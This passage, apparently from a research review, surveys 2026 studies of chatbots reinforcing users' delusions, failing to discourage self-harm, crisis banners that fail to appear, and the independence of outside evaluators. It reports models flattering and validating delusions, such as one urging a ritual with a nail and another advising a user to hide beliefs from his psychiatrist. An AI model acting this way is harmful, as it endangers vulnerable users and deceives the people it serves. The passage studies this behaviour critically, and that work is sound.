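| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

Comparing models with the original replies makes every model look better than it should. The researchers picked these stretches of conversation because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so a second attempt would usually go better even with the same model. GPT-4o showed delusional behavior in 50.3% of replies on its second attempt, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which came from GPT-4o. The ChatGPT app's instructions and memory may also have made the original replies worse. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's second attempt, and GPT-5.4 showed the behavior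 about 69% less often.

Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. A model with a low rate can also be unhelpful. Qwen3.5-9B rarely reinforced delusions, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. The judge agreed with human reviewers 77.9% of the time, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

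These percentages are not directly comparable with Transluce's, because they count replies and Transluce scores whole conversations. If a model reinforces a delusion in a share *r* of its replies, and each reply is independent, the share of conversations with at least one such reply is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

where *n* is the number of replies. A model that slips in 5% of replies would slip at least once in 40% of ten-reply conversations. Real slips cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a model can look excellent by one measure and mediocre by the other.

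Jordan News reported, without giving figures, that Chinese models reinforced delusional thinking more often than others in Transluce's test. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both release models that anyone can download, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between open and closed models. In Aquilina's study, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B confirmed delusions about as often as two small American open models. Qwen3.5-9B's low rate in DelusionEval is further evidence that Chinese models differ from one another.

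### Three studies with different designs

Three studies from 2026 help explain why models reinforce delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, by their own or their families' account. DelusionEval later drew its conversations from this collection. Aquilina and colleagues simulated each of 30 invented people twice, once with a delusion and once with the same distress but no delusion. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the City University of New York and King's College London, gave five models the same ready-made conversation and compared how they continued it.

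| Study | Users | Conversation length | Models | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 19 real people | Logs often of thousands of messages | Mostly GPT-4o | Signs of sycophancy in over 80% of chatbot messages |
| Aquilina and colleagues | 30 simulated people, with and without a delusion | 16 turns | Six | Delusion confirmed in under 5% to 61% of replies |
| Nicholls and colleagues | One person, played by a researcher | 0, 50 or 116 earlier turns | Five | Average risk of 0.12 to 1.91 out of 3 |

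Of the three, only the logs show what happened to real people, but they cannot show how another model would have responded to them. The paired simulations isolate the effect of the delusion by keeping everything else about the invented person the same. Nicholls's design isolates the effect of the earlier conversation, but it relies on a single story.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right. It comes partly from training, because developers reward the replies people prefer, and people often prefer agreement.

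The figure of over 80% from the real logs suggests that sycophancy is widespread in these conversations, but there is no comparison group, and chatbots may flatter people nearly as often when asked for help with a cover letter. The logs also don't represent typical users, because many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions.

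Sycophancy varies by subject. An Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophantic behavior in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Both subjects are common in delusions involving chatbots, where users may believe that they have a divine mission or that the chatbot loves them. Aquilina and colleagues also found that models reinforced harm most in conversations about spiritual or messianic delusions.

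"Sycophancy" can mean praise or validation, and Nicholls and colleagues measured the two separately. They defined validation as accepting the delusional premise as true. Praise was low in all five models and absent from several of the most harmful replies. GPT-4o scored 1.00 out of 3 for praise but 2.13 for validation. In the worst cases, a model built its next reply on the delusion without ever saying that the user was right. The reinforcing reply about the license plates does the same, since it contains no compliment and never says that the neighbors are sending messages. Training a model only to stop flattering people might not prevent this kind of reply.

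A chatbot can be warm without validating delusions. Nicholls told 404 Media, in *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, that design choices that increase intimacy and engagement could plausibly make delusions more likely, because people give more weight to a chatbot they like. But Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two safest models in the study, had the highest warmth score, and GPT-4o was the least warm of the five. Warmth may make anything a model says more persuasive, including advice to call a doctor.

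### The pull of earlier replies

A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. Models pick up patterns from that text, an ability known as in-context learning, which lets them keep to a user's preferred tone or format without being reminded. It can also lead a model that has already affirmed a user's theory ten times to affirm it again.

A small experiment from November 2026 fits this explanation. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) ran conversations between simulated users and models including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The models affirmed the users' claims in conversation but correctly criticized the same claims when Luthra presented them on their own, so they evidently had the knowledge to recognize the errors.

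Luthra then tried to correct the models partway through, for example by telling them to be honest or pointing out that their engagement had made the user more confident. After each correction, the models openly disagreed, but within a few turns of the user returning to the original theme, they affirmed the claims again. Luthra's best explanation is that one correction cannot outweigh all the affirmations already in the conversation.

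Luthra has not tested that explanation. Most of the interventions used only Claude Haiku 5.5, and the samples were small. The simulated users came from *AI induced psychosis* (Hua, 2025), and Hua chose them partly for how well they brought out the worst behavior. That may be why a Claude Haiku model did poorly here, while the earlier Haiku 4.5 rarely confirmed delusions in Aquilina's study. A direct test would keep the user's messages, replace the model's earlier affirmations with neutral replies, and check whether a correction then lasted.

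Luthra also found that models were more critical when the simulated user was an AI agent instead of a person. Only six personas were AI agents, but the result suggests that deference to people plays some part, alongside the influence of earlier replies.

Aquilina and colleagues also measured how long a model accepted the user's premises without a break. In conversations with a delusion, longer runs of acceptance were associated with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In matching conversations without a delusion, they were associated with slightly more (+0.26). The researchers suggest that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the model to intervene later. But a model that handles delusions badly would probably both accept the premises and fail to intervene, so the correlation does not show that accepting the premises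 makes later intervention less likely.

Earlier affirmations also don't fully explain this behavior. In DelusionEval, adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Repetition by the user usually isn't enough to make a chatbot affirm a falsehood, either. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating an ordinary falsehood. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of replies affirmed it. The highest figure is still well below the rates at which the weaker models confirmed delusions, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

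Some models may also mistake a delusion for fiction. In Nicholls's study, Grok 4.1 Fast's written reasoning sometimes noted that the user seemed to be role-playing, but Grok never asked whether he was. When he said that his reflection was a malevolent being, Grok confirmed this and told him to perform a ritual with a nail and a psalm. Moore, Mock and colleagues found similar reasoning in a large Qwen model, which often justified its replies by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. Asking the user would be an easy safeguard, but someone with a delusion would probably say it was all real, and the model would still have to respond well.

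### Recognizing distress without acting on it

A delusion can stop a model from helping with a danger it would otherwise respond to. In Aquilina's conversations, the simulated user became steadily more distressed and finally expressed thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. During that last stage, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed the user to professional or social support at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in 22% when the same user had one. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 37% to 11%.

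When the researchers asked the models to rate users' distress before replying, the models recognized it in at least 88% of the final messages in the delusional conversations, nearly as high a share as in the other conversations. Transluce's chief scientist partly blamed poor detection when models helped with suicide-related tasks, but better detection of distress would have achieved little in the delusional conversations, where the models needed to treat the delusion itself as a warning sign.

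Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies and offered help more often when the user expressed a delusion. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B also offered help more often in these cases, but it confirmed the delusion in 41% of replies, so a model can recommend a doctor and still reinforce the belief. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' emotions than GPT-5.5, which is a drawback if users who feel dismissed stop talking.

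Aquilina and colleagues then tried to improve the four open models with extra instructions. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce how often it confirmed delusions, but telling it to check for a delusion and then write itself a recommendation for how to reply did. The models that most needed this check were often bad at it. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not delusional.

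The study covered three kinds of delusion, in which users believed the AI was sentient, were emotionally dependent on it, or believed they had received a spiritual revelation. It did not cover persecutory delusions, such as the belief that aircraft are stealing one's thoughts. Chatbots might recognize these more easily, because they tend to sound less like philosophy or romance, but the study provides no evidence either way.

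### Whether longer conversations change the ranking

Nicholls and colleagues prepared a conversation in which a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The researcher talked to an early version of GPT-5 until the chatbot had taken a name, claimed to be conscious and begun helping Lee record evidence for his theory. The team then gave each of the five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, presenting the chatbot's replies as the model's own. Each model then answered test messages from Lee, including one about stopping his psychiatric medication and one about cutting off his family.

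Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several risky and protective behaviors, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the average scores across all three lengths.

| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The length of the earlier conversation changed the order of the three risky models. With no earlier conversation, Grok scored 1.65 for risk, about twice as high as Gemini (0.90) or GPT-4o (0.77). With all 116 turns, Gemini rose to 2.08 and GPT-4o to 2.12, roughly level with Grok. Testing only opening messages would therefore have made GPT-4o look much safer than Grok. The 116-turn averages for Gemini and GPT-4o appear to include three test messages not used at the shorter lengths, but both models' risk also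 rose significantly on the messages common to all three lengths.

GPT-4o at first told Lee that it had no consciousness, but by the end it was calling itself an emergent mind. Over time, Gemini did more to keep Lee's actions safe than to protect his grip on reality. For example, it urged him to stay on his medication, telling him it would help him keep recording glitches in the simulation. The advice was sound, but Lee would lose this reason to follow it as soon as he decided that the simulation worked differently.

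The two safer models generally became more careful as the conversation grew. GPT-5.2's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 with the first 50 turns, and Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 before falling to 2.47 with the full conversation. Claude often stopped the exchange, admitted that it had been wrong to encourage Lee's theory, and urged him to contact someone. In one reply, however, it told him that his awakening was real while trying to talk him out of recruiting followers. Both models remained safer than the three riskier ones, and the gap between the two groups widened.

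The study's main weakness is that it had one persona, Lee, and usually one reply to each test message. Lee's beliefs also became more extreme as the conversation went on, so the study cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. The safer models might never have led Lee to that point. Still, a real user can continue an old conversation after a company changes the model, and the new model then continues from what the old one wrote.

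DelusionEval also gives reason to doubt that safe models always improve as conversations get longer. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, showed more delusional behavior and discouraged violence less often when it received more of a real user's earlier messages. In another result, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. Lee's first 50 turns contained plain signs of illness, which may have made GPT-5.2 more cautious. Hundreds of messages from a real person may contain fainter signs, mixed in with much other material.

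Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, so its ranking of the newest models may not hold for someone hundreds of messages into a conversation. The gap between model generations is more likely to hold, since GPT-4o became much worse as conversations grew longer in Nicholls's study. Nobody has yet compared a large number of current models over very long conversations.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions

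These rates don't show that chatbots cause delusions or make them worse. Transluce's simulated users had no beliefs to change, so the judge could assess only whether the chatbot's replies were reinforcing, not how they would affect a real person.

Experiments show that chatbots can change ordinary beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. People believed the theory more after talking with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom talked to an AI about a real conflict in their lives. After one conversation with an agreeable AI, participants were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize or make up.

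The effect in Costello's experiments was far from psychosis. A later correction reversed it, which would not happen with a delusion. The chatbot was also following instructions to persuade, whereas a sycophantic chatbot mostly follows the user. The experiments make it more plausible that a chatbot could strengthen a belief that is still forming, but they provide little evidence about someone who is already ill.

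The real chat logs are more direct evidence, but they don't establish cause. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, or either side declared romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers accept that such messages may keep people talking, or that people who are becoming ill may talk for longer and prompt more of these messages. They also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but case notes cannot show how those patients would have fared without it.

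The timing of public reports also suggests that sycophancy may play a role. According to Nicholls and colleagues, few reports linked delusions to GPT-4o until about a year after its release, when updates had made it more sycophantic. They caution that people may simply have started paying more attention.

A chatbot could worsen an existing illness, for instance by delaying treatment. In one test reply, GPT-4o encouraged Lee to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. A real patient who took that advice could go without care for longer, but nobody has measured how often this happens. Researchers cannot ethically assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that reinforces their delusions, but they could follow patients who already use chatbots through a change of model and check whether relapses fell compared with similar patients who do not use chatbots.

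## The model and the app people use

The company that runs a consumer app can change how conversations go without retraining the model. An API test, such as Transluce's comparison of old and new models, can therefore make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it is in the app.

### What an app adds to a model

A conversation on Claude.ai starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions from Anthropic that come before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes these prompts, which include guidance on handling sensitive conversations. A model reached through an API gets only the instructions that the developer or tester supplies, if any.

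An app may also remember earlier chats, whereas a tester using an API usually starts each conversation from scratch. The app may not use the model that the user chose. By October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations to models it considered safer. Apps may also run other software alongside the model, such as filters that block some messages, reminders to take a break during long sessions, and classifiers that look for signs of a crisis and can trigger a banner with crisis resources.

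Some of these features could either reduce or increase the risk. Suppose the sleepless warehouse supervisor opens a new chat and asks for help with a business plan. A model tested through an API receives only what he writes in that chat. An app with memory may also tell the model that he has hardly slept for a week, which could make its reply more careful. But the app may also describe his theory about bank loans as a project they have been working on together, and the model may continue it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, suspect that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions, but they could not test this.

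Some of the companies' own figures also come from tests of the model rather than the app. Anthropic ran its tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. Opus 4.5's score of 86% in longer conversations could therefore be higher or lower on Claude.ai.

### Comparing the same model in both places

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their APIs differ from their apps. Transluce found that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in the app. A particular model may still do better in its app on some behaviors and worse on others. The finding covers only these three companies' apps, not those of Meta, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

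Without such access, testing an app is slow. Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through the API. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. The AI model Kimi K2 played the user for 20 turns. In the app tests, research assistants copied each of its messages into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the reply back. They ran 56 conversations in total, 14 for each combination of model and interface.

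Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors, such as delusion reinforcement, and four helpful ones, such as referring the user to outside help. They also rated the intensity of each behavior from 1 to 3. GPT-4o's harmful behavior was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app. The largest difference was in referrals, which GPT-4o made 40 times more often in the app. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app than through the API.

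The GPT-5 result is consistent with Transluce's finding about the app. One possible explanation is that GPT-5's safety training had already produced most of the behavior the app's instructions describe, while GPT-4o depended more on those instructions. Rerouting could also explain GPT-4o's better results in the app. If OpenAI was already rerouting sensitive conversations during the tests, a safer model may have written some of the replies graded as GPT-4o's.

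With only 14 conversations in each group, the exact ratios are uncertain. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores, although the main results were the same with either grader. The researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next, but this excluded memory, one of the main differences between the app and the API.

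*Changes over time*

The same study shows that such a comparison can quickly go out of date. An earlier project, SpiralBench, tested GPT-5 through the same API in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that a system may no longer exist the day after its safety test. But the reversal may reflect a deliberate update rather than unexplained drift. OpenAI's own results from that month include a version of GPT-5 labeled October 3, and the October test may have used this improved version. An outside tester still could not have known about the update from the model's name.

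### The retired models

GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 were no longer available in the companies' apps when Transluce ran its study, so it could test them only through APIs. Transluce acknowledges that the models may have behaved differently in the apps because of different instructions and safeguards. Their delusion reinforcement rates in the study therefore don't measure how often the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps reinforced users' delusions.

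Transluce found that newer models behave much the same in both places, but the older ones may not have, so this problem remains. Kirgis and colleagues tested only one of the three, GPT-4o, and it behaved very differently in the app.

*Delusions*

The Princeton results suggest that API tests exaggerate ChatGPT's improvement but get its direction right. In the app, GPT-4o's harmful behavior was three times as intense as GPT-5's. Compared with the app, GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high through the API and GPT-5 scored somewhat lower, so the gap was roughly sixfold or more.

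As a rough calculation, if the apps had a similar effect on the older models in Transluce's study and halved their rates, the range would fall from 69%–82% to about 35%–41%. The worst of the newest models, at 36%, would then be no better than the older generation, but the best model's rate, at 2%, would still be far lower. Halving probably overstates the effect. Transluce counts a conversation once, however many times the model reinforces the delusion, so making the behavior half as intense would usually reduce the rate by less than half. Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 may also have improved less in their apps than GPT-4o did, or not at all.

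The apps could even have made the older models' replies worse, since the apps' memory feature may have contributed to the delusional replies in the real chat logs used for DelusionEval. Kirgis and colleagues tested with memory switched off, so their result could make the GPT-4o app look safer than it was for someone who had used it for months.

*Referrals to human help*

The limit on testing matters more for Transluce's finding that newer models direct users to human support much more often. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so at similar rates. Comparing the two only through the API would have shown a large improvement that app users did not experience.

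ChatGPT users did get better-timed referrals. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end of the conversation, which is safer for a user whose condition is getting worse. Later models may also refer people more often than GPT-5 did, so this result reduces the likely size of the improvement for ChatGPT users but doesn't rule one out.

GPT-5 was still far from ideal in the app. It flattered the user almost once per reply, more often than it challenged anything the user said. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call 988, then kept sending messages while claiming to be in an ambulance and finally at the hospital. ChatGPT responded positively throughout and never questioned the story.

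*Suicide*

The Princeton study cannot show whether the GPT-4o app endorsed suicide less often than the API did, because none of its 14 opening messages was about suicide. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got ChatGPT to write suicide notes, which shows that the app's safeguards sometimes failed, but not how often.

OpenAI estimates from real-use data that the updated GPT-5 gives 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies than the version from August 15, 2025. That comparison doesn't cover the change from GPT-4o either.

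The API comparison remains good evidence that the models themselves have improved, because it tested old and new ones in the same way. That improvement also matters to people who use other companies' products built on these models, which may have few safeguards of their own. The comparison is weaker evidence of how much safer ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini became for their users. If the makers of these apps kept an old version's instructions and safeguards, they could help show how much by restoring them in a closed test.

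### How Claude's crisis banner works

Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm is a small AI model that scans live conversations on Claude.ai. It looks for moments when a user might benefit from more support, including possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm. When it flags one, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call or resources for the user's country.

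The contacts come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a checked list of crisis services in more than 170 countries. People in the United States and Canada see the 988 line, for example, and people in Britain see the Samaritans. A maintained list is safer than a number the model generates from its training, which may be out of date or belong to another country.

The classifier also flags fiction, so a novelist may see the banner while working on a chapter. This does little harm, because the novelist can ignore it and keep writing. It therefore makes sense to show the banner even when the signs of crisis are weak. The man who asks for a story about a father like himself could also see it, even if Claude takes his request for ordinary fiction.

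The banner doesn't change Claude's reply, so a user may see the banner beside a story that Claude should not have written. When Anthropic described the classifier, it published scores for its models' replies but not how often the classifier misses a crisis or flags a harmless conversation.

### Whether banners appear when they should

The most detailed independent evidence comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different company's banner. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises people on how urgently they need medical care, on January 7, 2026. The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, tested its web version from January 9 to 11.

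Seven of the researchers' scenarios involved suicidal thoughts, ranging between a wish not to wake up and active thoughts with a method in mind. They wrote two versions of each, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They submitted each of the 14 versions 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend had played down the problem, which produced 224 responses.

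A banner linking to the 988 line appeared for only four of the 14 versions and in none of the 160 responses for the other ten. The clearest case was a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had a method in mind and was asking for help. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, but never when it also included normal lab results, even though such results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The extra medical text may have made the software less likely to detect a crisis, but the experiment could not establish the cause.

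Ramaswamy and colleagues also call the banner "paradoxically inverted" because it appeared less often for patients who had identified a method. It appeared for one of the six versions with a method, compared with three of the other eight. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. If four banners were assigned at random to the 14 versions, those six would get one or none about 41% of the time. There is much stronger evidence that the banner was unreliable than that it was less likely to appear for patients in greater danger.

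In all 32 responses, even when the banner was missing, ChatGPT Health recommended that the 27-year-old see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The study's physicians had judged both that and an immediate trip to the emergency department acceptable. The banner would have added someone to contact straight away. A model and a separate safeguard can make up for each other's failures in this way, as they did in the audit of the Ash chatbot.

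Each message in the test asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, and each conversation ended after one exchange. Someone writing more naturally might trigger the banner more reliably, or only later, after saying more. The results also cover only the product's first week, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since. They are not evidence about the banners on Claude.ai or Gemini.

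A later test found similar problems with another safeguard. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which is meant to alert a parent when a child may be in serious danger. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. A tester posing as a 13-year-old discussed self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. There was also no alert after a 30-minute conversation in which the tester wrote about planning suicide, or after an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

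OpenAI has more reason to be cautious with these alerts than with banners. A false alert could expose something a teenager had said in confidence, or make the teenager stop confiding in anyone, so waiting for stronger signs is reasonable. But that does not explain why no alert was sent after a tester wrote of planning suicide. Most of the 4,000 prompts tested other things, such as whether ChatGPT would do children's homework, so far fewer conversations tested the alerts than the title suggests.

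## Independence, company access and published data

The Princeton researchers who tested the ChatGPT app had to copy every message by hand. Transluce had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for its own comparison, so it needed the cooperation of companies it was judging. The study's independence depends on four separate questions: who paid for it, who chose what to measure, who could change or delay the results, and who can check them now.

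### Money, measures and control over the results

No AI company paid for the study, but employees of Anthropic and OpenAI supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and almost a third of the revenue came from Anthropic's staff alone. Transluce's independence policy can stop donors from influencing a report, but donors who dislike the report could still give less the next year. Some of them may want tough tests of their own employer's models. Even so, Transluce would find it hard to lose the donations from Anthropic's staff.

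The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, which could reduce this dependence. It goes too far in saying that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they pick. Transluce also tested models from Meta, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and others, and testers can use a developer's API without being chosen by the developer.

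Transluce defined the 14 behaviors with its clinical working group and does not credit any company with helping. OpenAI and Anthropic influenced the study indirectly by supplying usage patterns that changed how the simulated users wrote. If a company's scan had missed its most troubled users, the simulated users could have become milder without anyone outside the company knowing.

Companies often have a say over what an outside evaluator publishes. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, worked with Anthropic under three sets of terms in the fall of 2026. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have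 vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, though METR made minor changes after receiving the company's feedback. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

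Any power that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had over the mental health study would come from the agreements they signed. Transluce published a template of these agreements, so readers can check the standard terms on review, delay and confidentiality, though the template may not include changes that one company negotiated. The study reports that older models from all three companies reinforced delusions or mania in most conversations, so none of the companies kept that finding out. Readers cannot tell from the published results whether anything else was left out, so the terms matter even when the findings are unflattering.

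### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce also published a disclosure under AEF-1, a standard for independent outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, issued the standard on December 4, 2025.

Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested must not control the evaluator financially or organizationally. The evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including any stake in the evaluator held by a competitor of the tested company. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor. The standard therefore allows some conflicts if the evaluator discloses them. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on a survey of 28 earlier works, had already proposed a similar checklist so that readers could interpret a result in light of the conditions that produced it.

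Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has too many gaps. Its employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses someone who left a company last month, recently consulted for it or has an offer from it. By comparison, the journal PNAS counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from the mental health study. Luke Hewitt, a co-author of Transluce's report, had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion. OpenAI also lists Hewitt as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o, which describes the model's safety testing. Transluce's report evaluated GPT-4o, and the model did badly, so there is no sign that Hewitt's connection to OpenAI helped the company. An evaluator could disclose past consulting under AEF-1's general rule on conflicts, but a fixed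 look-back period like PNAS's would require it.

AEF-1 bars control by the tested company but not expressly by its competitors, so in principle OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses only Anthropic. This other gap matters less here because Transluce tested chatbots from eight developers at once, and control by any of them would have broken the rule.

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. It therefore made its disclosure under a standard from a body it leads, which is weaker assurance than a disclosure under someone else's rules. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, arguing that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies had the same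 ties to the groups that inspected them.

This is a good reason not to take an evaluator's word that it is independent, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. The companies would have welcomed the mental health study's headline finding that newer models are much safer. That finding is easier to believe because university researchers using other methods, including real chat logs, also found large improvements in several newer models.

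### The case for company access and the case against it

Company access gave Transluce information about how real users write to ChatGPT and Claude, and a way to compare the APIs with the apps. Transluce could not have obtained either alone. The information made it harder for critics to dismiss the simulated users as clinicians' guesswork, and the comparison was needed to tell whether the API results applied to the products most people use.

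Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a general argument for giving outside evaluators access. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, but outside evaluators can examine that material and report their conclusions. Anthropic also says these evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators who lack access or resources may achieve little. Apollo was writing about evaluators placed inside companies, but Transluce's app comparison also required access.

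The main argument against relying on access is that a company can refuse it next time. An evaluator that expects to need the company again has an incentive to soften its wording or leave a difficult question for later, even if no one asks it to. An agreement about one study can protect that study's text, but it does little to remove this incentive. Bak-Coleman lists the incentive among the problems that AEF-1 cannot address. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

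In September 2026, less than three weeks after the study came out, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with conditions meant to reduce this pressure. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed it. The letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and for companies to redact only certain kinds of sensitive information, for a limited time. It also calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after unflattering findings. Transluce relies on donations from AI company employees, so it falls short of that last condition unless its other donors would replace any donations it lost.

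The problem affects some findings more than others. Transluce compared old and new models through APIs, and others can repeat much of that work while the companies keep those models available. The app comparison is harder to repeat because outsiders would need similar permission or have to do a lot of manual copying. However, its result hardly favored the companies, since it found little extra safety in their apps.

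*Position* (2025), a paper on outside testing of proprietary systems, argues that an evaluation is hard to fully trust if the evaluator has no privacy from the company being tested. When a tester uses an API, every message from the simulated user passes through the developer's servers. A developer that recognized the tester's account could in principle give it a more careful version of the model. There is no evidence that this happened in Transluce's study. Someone could check by running a sample of the same personas from an ordinary account and comparing the results.

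### What outsiders can check

Transluce could publish far more of its evidence than METR could, because conversations with invented people contain no private patient information and little confidential company information. Outsiders can read each conversation in the SimMH-Chat dataset alongside the judges' decisions and the rubrics used to make them.

This makes it practical to check the automated judges. A clinician could draw 200 relevant conversations at random from an older model and 200 from a newer one, then apply the same rubric without seeing the judge's answers. At five minutes each, that would take about 33 hours. If the clinician found delusion reinforcement in 69% of the older model's conversations and 36% of the newer one's, the gap of 33 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 9 points. One person could confirm or overturn the study's largest finding for a pair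 of models in about a week. Checking the suicide results would take much longer because the behavior is so rare.

A psychiatrist who disagreed with the rubrics, and thought a story with a hopeful ending should not count as harmful, could also change that rule and score the transcripts again. Statisticians could calculate how much results vary between personas, which would give better margins of error than the rough ones the published totals allow.

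OpenAI and Anthropic hold the real chats, and MHUsage only summarizes them, so outsiders cannot confirm that the simulated users match the real ones. Outsiders also cannot inspect most of the filters and classifiers in the apps. After a company withdraws a model from its API, researchers can still read the model's transcripts but cannot run new conversations with it.

The evaluation tools that Transluce plans to release by the end of 2026 would also help anyone who wants to rerun the whole study. The study's announcement lists the datasets and disclosure documents among its releases, but not the tools. A skilled team could already build its own simulator from the published personas, but its results might differ because using a different model to play the user can change the scores. According to Axios, Transluce also aims to adapt its approach to other subjects, possibly including eating disorders,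 harmful manipulation and political persuasion.

### Whether developers can train to the test

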